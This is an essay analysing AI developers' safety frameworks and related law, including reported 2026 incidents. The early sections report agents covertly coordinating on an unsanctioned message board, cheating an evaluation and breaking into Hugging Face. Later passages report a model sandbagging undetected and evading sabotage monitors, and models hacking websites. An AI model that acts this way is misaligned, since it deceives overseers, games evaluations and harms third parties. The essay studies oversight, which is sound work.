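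Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

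OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model most responsible as a research prototype for internal use only. This matters because the 2025 framework required most safeguards only before a release, and required the full set during development only if a model was rated Critical or forecast to become so. The one exception was that a model rated High in cybersecurity also needed safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment. Whether an evaluation with about 1,200 agents counts as a deployment is debatable.

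OpenAI was not monitoring the prototype's behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of its most capable models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It did not monitor all of the other runs in which a model could use tools.

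Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June from a cybersecurity tool, which appears to have been separate from the monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A low estimate of the model's ability may have influenced them, but by then they also had direct evidence of what the agents were doing.

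No account of the break-in describes damage close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so it was not a severe harm by OpenAI's definition. A framework for severe harms could reasonably have left it to ordinary security staff. The break-in still tested the framework, because the same failure could be much worse with a more capable model or a more important target.

### A Critical rating before a new framework

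In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation. In July the company had relied on an estimate that turned out to be too low, but with Astra it treated uncertainty about the estimate as enough reason to take precautions.

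On 18 August, OpenAI announced broader changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also wanted an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported it was already rewriting.

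In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

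In June, staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. Under the new rule, they need a good reason not to pause one. If a pause costs $100,000 and prevents an intrusion that would cost $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. Staff should therefore usually pause even when they think the alarm is probably false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That makes it more like the $2 billion precaution that divided the experts than the $20 million security audits that all of them would buy. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

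OpenAI confirmed its first Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too. In assessments led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

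In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and continued development on a smaller scale under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. These steps were arguably consistent with the 2025 rule, which allowed development to continue once OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. But OpenAI wrote those safeguards, judged them and released the model within four weeks of its first warning about Astra.

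Outsiders can't easily assess whether the remaining risk was low enough. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, that asked for forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts and each had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and account monitoring, might still stop the attack. Without an estimate of how well all the safeguards work together, nobody outside the company can check whether the risk was "sufficiently minimized".

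### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for more demanding evidence. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk that a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. When the paper was published, the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

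Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's strictest safeguards applied after evaluations had shown, or forecasts had suggested, that a model was dangerous. With a safety case, the company would have to argue that a training run is acceptably safe before continuing it, even if the model had crossed no threshold. The choice of categories would then matter less, but the company would still have to decide which failures to rule out, and it could overlook one.

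OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had announced tighter isolation a month before this happened, so one round of repairs was not enough. The company now organises its precautions by stage, from containment during research to internal use and then release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own. The company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

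OpenAI's November account describes practices and does not set out a new list of tests for choosing risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, covers the risk of models circumventing oversight, in some cases even when OpenAI uses them only internally.

### A bad list or a bad estimate?

One explanation for the July failure is that the measurability test led OpenAI to give less weight to a relevant threat. The break-in combined hacking skill with the ability to act alone for days and a tendency to get around controls. OpenAI tracked only the hacking skill. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were research categories, so they had no thresholds and led to stronger safeguards mainly when a model also had a dangerous ability of another kind.

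Pachocki's explanation suggests instead that OpenAI chose the right risks to track but made a bad estimate about one model. OpenAI had described the danger in its April 2025 entry on cybersecurity, where it warned that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing (isolated computing environments) or monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI also believes, based on tests after the event, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but failed to apply them to a research prototype.

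The second explanation fits the immediate facts better. The threat appears in the framework's main table, so it is hard to argue that the selection tests hid it. Moving autonomy to the tracked list might not have helped either, because an evaluation that underestimated the prototype's hacking ability could have underestimated its autonomy too.

But the bad estimate doesn't excuse the plan that depended on it. OpenAI had warned in its own framework that any one-time test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. An obvious scenario to plan for was therefore a model more capable than its test results suggested, in an evaluation that nobody was monitoring. A decision-first planner would have valued that scenario because it exposes a weakness. OpenAI instead prioritized the work it considered most dangerous, which is a ranking by likelihood and harm even if nobody attached numbers to it. Some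 ranking was understandable because monitoring was so expensive, but OpenAI left too little protection in case the ranking was wrong.

The measurability test may also have contributed. It requires evaluations of what a model can do (capability), but the break-in also depended on what a model tends to do when it has the chance (propensity). OpenAI later built a propensity test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, which gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Without the safeguards on OpenAI's released products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

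OpenAI produced this test within about seven weeks of the break-in, which suggests that the behaviour could have been measured earlier and that nobody had given the work enough priority. The test would have been harder to design before the break-in, because the agents had not yet shown researchers exactly what to test for. Still, a developer that tracks only what it can already measure has little reason to build new measurements quickly. OpenAI's promise to research the other categories was supposed to correct for this, but it had no deadline.

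Astra's results make the problem more pressing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

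These results came from tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to misbehave, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted. They concern sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI left without thresholds in 2025. The company can now measure both well enough to compare successive models, so difficulty measuring them no longer looks like a good reason to leave them off the tracked list.

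## Anthropic: from fixed thresholds to arguments about risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own. The policy originally consisted of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model could do a certain dangerous thing. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied mainly on written arguments about how large the risk is.

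Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows the older design most clearly. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and every model had to meet ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-3 had one set of protections against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

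A capability threshold like this stands in for a risk estimate. When Anthropic set the threshold, it reasoned roughly that a model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such harm, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. After that, staff only had to test what each model could do. The drawback is that the threshold stays the same even if the number of would-be attackers changes.

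Likelihood still had some influence on what Anthropic tested. Anthropic consulted expert forecasters, among others, when choosing its thresholds, and staff had to make a compelling case that they had mapped the "most likely and consequential" threat models. They also had to argue that no omitted threat model carried substantial risk. OpenAI's five tests include no similar requirement. But Anthropic did not quantify "likely" or "substantial", so careful readers could disagree about whether staff had met the requirements.

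### Safeguards for an ability nobody had confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, and it later called the decision precautionary. Opus 4 had done well enough in tests that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop a weapon.

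Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on anyone who thought a model was safe. To keep a model at ASL-2, staff had to test a version without the safety training that might hide its abilities, allow for improvements that a realistic attacker could make, and forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of tests. If they could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The company expected that staff might be unable to show this convincingly for a long time, even if they had no evidence that the model was close to the threshold.

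The break-even arithmetic shows that "we cannot rule it out" is a sensible trigger for safeguards only when they are cheap. Suppose that a model with the dangerous ability would add one percentage point to the ten-year chance of a $100 billion attack, and that the safeguards would prevent half of the added risk. The safeguards are then worth $500 million if the model has the ability and nothing if it doesn't. If they cost $50 million, they are worth buying when there is more than a 10% chance that the model has the ability. If they cost $400 million, the chance has to be above 80%. A developer who can't rule out the ability may well put the chance above 10%, but has no particular reason to put it above 80%.

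If Anthropic was wrong to worry about Opus 4, it adopted safeguards it did not need. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, AI filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and these can block legitimate biology research as well as weapons work. Anthropic planned exemptions for trusted users, but vetting those users takes effort. It also expected the security standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Nine months after the decision, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the safeguards had imposed "reasonable costs" on the company. That judgement does not include the effect on scientists whose questions went unanswered.

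Anthropic also reduced the burden of its security standard by leaving some attackers out. Version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 decision, excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. This argument puts probability first, and it is reasonable if the probabilities are right. But a thief who published the weights could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not patch the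 leak as it could a jailbreak. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic released Version 3 on 24 February 2026. The first of several reasons given in its announcement was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Claude now passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

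Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But Anthropic (2026) admitted on 10 February that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

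Ambiguous results only partly explain the rewrite. Under the old rule, they led to stronger safeguards, so the public was no less protected. Anthropic complained that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. They had not acted on their own, and Anthropic said the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The difficulty of the next safeguards was a bigger problem. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but it expected them to require protection against hackers working for states. It cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, which called the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and above so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would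 defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic also argued that one company cannot fix a risk that depends on many companies. If Anthropic stopped and others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and covers four abilities.

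| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same for well-funded teams, probably with security against state hackers |
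| Sabotage by a misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | AI systems will not make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automating research in AI and other key fields | Research stronger security, log all critical development work and search the logs for problems | Neither states, company insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

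Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must explain how it chose its threat models, present evidence for each, state how much risk remains after safeguards and say whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Outside review is compulsory only when a trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need.

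Anthropic gave up a strong commitment when it made this change. Under Version 2.2, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If even temporary measures couldn't do this, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. In Version 3.4, it promises to delay development only in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that can automate AI research, or when every rival with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic does not. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

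### How the policy chooses scenarios

Anthropic considers a sabotage scenario if an AI system could plausibly carry out the sabotage "if directed toward this goal", regardless of how likely the AI is to have that goal. The scenario's likelihood then affects how much work the developer has to do. While the risk is "merely plausible", the argument for safety can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the AI cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need evidence from monitoring, restrictions on what AI systems can access, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people.

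This is a sensible way to combine the two views, because a developer can start work on a threat without estimating its probability and doesn't have to spend equally on every plausible threat. However, Anthropic doesn't define when a risk becomes more than plausible, so the developer decides when extra evidence is required, even though it has to pay for that evidence.

Anthropic is more specific about weapons makers. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. It says it focuses on teams that are realistic for threat actors, which excludes a lone genius with unlimited money. Testers can then ask whether such a team, using the model, could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world that has only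 the AI models of 2023, much as OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in May 2026. The original, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), covered any significant help a model gave to teams with expert support if the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording is stricter in that it covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19. But it covers only help that replaces scarce experts, and a model might help just as much by speeding up the work of experts the team already has.

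Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where very fast progress from automated research could be dangerous, but for now it formally tests only AI research. One reason is that AI research is easier to assess and probably plays to AI's current strengths. The other is that faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats. The first reason resembles OpenAI's measurability test, while the second is about how much damage the scenario could lead to. Anthropic would have a weaker case for starting with AI research if the second were false.

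Even this easier field has been hard to measure. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified this in April and revised it again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a measure of AI development normally grows 9-fold each year, doubling the speed means it grows 81-fold. Anthropic says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles kept the overall pace the same, because the trend might continue.

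### From a new pathogen to a rating of "low"

Anthropic's 186-page second Risk Report, published in August 2026, covers its models up to 15 July. A detailed review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes much of the report's reasoning. The threat model for new biological weapons is the most useful to examine because it includes probabilities.

In the scenario, a well-funded group uses AI to help design a pathogen that could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic divides the path to disaster into three steps and gives a range for each.

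| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A particular group tries to develop the weapon | 1–10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Someone releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident | 5–20% per decade |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives each group a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups. It considers 1 in 50, or roughly 0.2% a year, to be at the high end.

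This range is too wide to settle whether some precautions are worth buying. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of another event like COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If we take $100 billion as a cautious figure for that 1% chance, the expected damage from an event of that size is $20 billion a year at the top of the range and $50 million at the bottom. A precaution that cost $1 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth buying at the top, where it would save $2 billion a year, but not at the bottom, where it would save $5 million.

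Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low, because large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and the estimated chance of an accidental release looks small given the history of such accidents. Mowshowitz also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much help the AI gives. This objection is the most important for a developer, because Anthropic controls only the part of the risk that Claude adds, and the three probabilities do not separate that part from the rest.

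Anthropic judges how much Claude helps people by looking at its models' performance on realistic biology tasks, trials comparing people working with and without AI, and experts' impressions. In one study, models from 2025 made people 1.42 times as effective. The more recent Claude Mythos 5 seemed to help considerably, but Anthropic gave weight to its poor strategic judgement and limited ability to come up with ideas. Mowshowitz replies that a model with poor strategic judgement could still be enough for a group that lacks only one or two pieces of technical knowledge.

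The next part of the argument depends on the classifiers, in which Anthropic had found a serious failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The traffic, from around 50,000 people, was labelled as internal. Anthropic worried most that it might have similar gaps elsewhere. After disclosing the failure, it raised its February rating of known-weapons risk from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this revision quiet and retroactive. The February argument had been wrong about a basic fact, and better reasoning about attackers would not have corrected the error.

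Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from biological weapons was low but not negligible. It has no strict definition of "low", so nobody can check whether the estimates justify the rating. Mowshowitz accepts the rating for now but thinks a 2% chance per decade would make this an extremely important risk. Anthropic says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk". This is partly true for new biological weapons, because Anthropic estimates the chance of a disaster but rates the risk from its own models only in words.

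The other threat models rely on words even more. For misaligned AI, Anthropic breaks the risk into the probability of a problem, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent, but it estimates these in terms such as "low" and "very unlikely". It raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after recent security incidents. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review old records.

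Anthropic says its staff have no consensus on how likely automated research is to cause a disaster, only that very large effects are "at least plausible". It concentrates on a scenario chosen for its usefulness to decisions, which it calls the "most decision-relevant" version of the threat. In this scenario, automated research feeds on itself until a measure of AI development grows at least a thousandfold a year, rather than the usual ninefold or so. A doubling of the normal pace, which means growth of about 81-fold a year, serves as an early warning.

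The evidence about that threat is getting weaker. The internal-only Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of the problems in a test built from research problems that Anthropic had already solved. The company thinks 85% would indicate a full replacement for its researchers. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. The review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" and had overlooked the danger of research speeding up substantially before full automation.

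In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The rule for doubtful results has also changed since Opus 4. Version 3.4 omits the old requirement to treat a model as over the threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise. The company must now say whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold and explain why.

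### Is a flexible policy still a commitment?

Mowshowitz still takes Anthropic's thresholds seriously but no longer expects the company to apply them exactly as written. If a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect Anthropic, or any other leading developer, to change the threshold or find a way around it. An obviously dangerous model that fell below the threshold would probably still get stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has generally made good decisions about which models to release, but argues that developers should honour their thresholds even when doing so seems unnecessary. People rushing to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply, and if-then commitments were meant to settle what developers would do before they were under that pressure.

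Anthropic's reply about ambiguous thresholds only partly answers this. It is a good reason to ask for a full argument instead of a pass-or-fail result, because a test that can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one is a poor basis for any decision. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be free to continue when the argument turns out to be weak. The company needs its other reply for that, that it would achieve little by stopping alone.

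This amounts to claiming that *r* is small in the break-even formula, because a pause by Anthropic prevents little of the loss if rivals would soon release an equally dangerous model. The claim is weaker when Anthropic is ahead. Its August Risk Report acknowledges that its work speeds up its competitors, who copy its models' outputs, learn from its research and attract investment by pointing to its success. A pause would presumably slow them down somewhat.

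*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more favourable. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It also values the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic introduced with Version 3. But both depend largely on what the company chooses to report about itself, and GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

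The roadmap has had some success, even though its goals are not binding. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The system beat the best entry from people competing for bounties in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounty programmes took weeks or months. A company can evidently make progress on safety without a rule that forces it to stop. However, Anthropic set this goal and graded the result itself, and success did not require it to delay a profitable model.

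A better test would come if Anthropic had to keep its promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead. The promise applies only if the company has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic wrote that threshold and has already revised it twice. It also has to judge how close its rivals are, although they may keep their best models secret, as Anthropic did with Model 2 until August.

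## European and Californian law: which risks must be considered

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own lists of threats, and both have done so. European and Californian legislators have limited that freedom by requiring the largest developers to assess certain risks. Under both laws, a developer must assess a foreseeable risk even if nobody thinks it likely. Neither law requires a numerical estimate of its probability.

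### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, companies have extra duties if their general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65) limits the term to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain" and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health or basic rights, on safety and security, or on society in general. Because these effects can be either actual or reasonably foreseeable, a harm that has never happened can count.

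Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. It sets out the steps for safety and security.

| Step | What the developer does | Where likelihood comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Includes four specified risks and looks for others | Helps to settle doubtful cases |
| Write scenarios | Describes how each risk might materialise | No stated role |
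| Model the risk | Specifies the pathways from the model to the harm | No stated role |
| Estimate the risk | Judges "the probability and severity of harm" | Required, in words or numbers |
| Decide whether to accept it | Compares the model with risk tiers and adds a safety margin | Optional, since tiers must be based on abilities but may also use risk estimates |

The four specified risks are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that follows the Code must assess all four for every covered model and can't drop one because it is improbable or hard to measure. OpenAI's framework had no thresholds for loss of control as a whole, and the company had removed persuasion from its list.

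To find other risks, developers start with five broad types from the Act's definition and consider examples such as accidents in critical infrastructure and concentration of power. They must also consider serious incidents and near misses. They then look at features such as how fast a harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse. Likelihood isn't one of the listed features, although the drafters wanted doubtful cases interpreted in light of probability and severity. The drafters also invoked the precautionary principle and concluded that developers should extrapolate from current trends in AI research and adoption when identifying risks.

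The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk but doesn't set a minimum number. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, if its new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. It loses this exemption if it can reasonably foresee a "materially different" scenario for the new model, which gives it some incentive not to search thoroughly for new scenarios.

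A developer must estimate probability, but Samwald and colleagues accept "unlikely" as an estimate. A regulator would learn little from that word because it could describe a chance of 1% or 10%, and the $2 billion precaution in the worked example was worth buying only if the chance of an attack was above 4%.

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The safety margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that fail. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. Before release, it must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning.

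### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

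- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, a test similar to OpenAI's net-new test. It doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Probability still seems to matter, because it would be hard to call a risk material without some view of its likelihood, but developers don't have to write down an estimate. By contrast, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a New York bill, the RAISE Act, that would have covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. Read literally, that wording would exclude almost every catastrophe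 in this field, because even the most worried expert in the worked example put the chance of an attack at 5%.

California's thresholds for harm are far lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's severity test, so probability matters more when a developer decides what to do about a risk the law covers. If an attack would cost $1 billion instead of $100 billion, the probability at which the $20 million security audits break even rises from 0.04% to 4%. A developer could therefore be right to assess a risk and then decide not to pay for a precaution.

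Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

### OpenAI's procedure for both laws

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as applying parts of the older Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI took the phrase "foreseeable and material" from Californian law and the four risk categories from the Code, and it added California's list of crimes to the loss-of-control category.

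OpenAI gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, while California also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that put 500 people in hospital without killing anyone would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI develops scenarios for each category, tests a model's abilities and uses the results to assign it to one of three tiers. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, it may treat the model as if it has. The company says it estimates both probability and severity for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but its tiers describe only what a model can do. For cyber offence, the top two tiers closely resemble the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

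The tiers for loss of control are the largest change. A model reaches the second tier if it performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. The Code requires these tiers, so the law probably led OpenAI to write thresholds for a risk that its own five tests had left out. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the Code unless they are in the fuller version that OpenAI must give the AI Office.

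It is also unclear whether OpenAI uses the tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses the company of breaking SB 53 by not assigning the tiers to its models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and Astra since publishing the framework, and neither model's safety documentation mentioned the tiers. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

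Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies can choose their own rules but must then follow them. A company that promises to assess more risks therefore takes on more legal duties, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

### What "foreseeable" asks

People estimate an event's probability in advance, from what they know at the time. Courts and regulators usually assess foreseeability after something has gone wrong, by asking whether a careful developer should have considered it, and they can find an event foreseeable even if it was unlikely.

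Suppose a developer lists 200 independent scenarios and correctly gives each a 0.5% chance of happening in the next year. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will happen. If one does, investigators will ask only about that one. The developer has a reasonable defence if it can show that it considered the scenario, estimated the odds and had a good reason not to take a precaution. If it left out every scenario with less than a 1% chance, it has no record of having considered this one.

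Developers therefore benefit legally from documenting scenarios they consider unlikely, which a planner who selects only by probability might leave out. But the same documents can help the other side in court, because they prove that the developer knew about the danger. Writing down a cheap precaution and then not taking it may look worse than never having thought of it. A developer gets the most protection from a record that explains what it did about each scenario and why.

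### California's case against OpenAI

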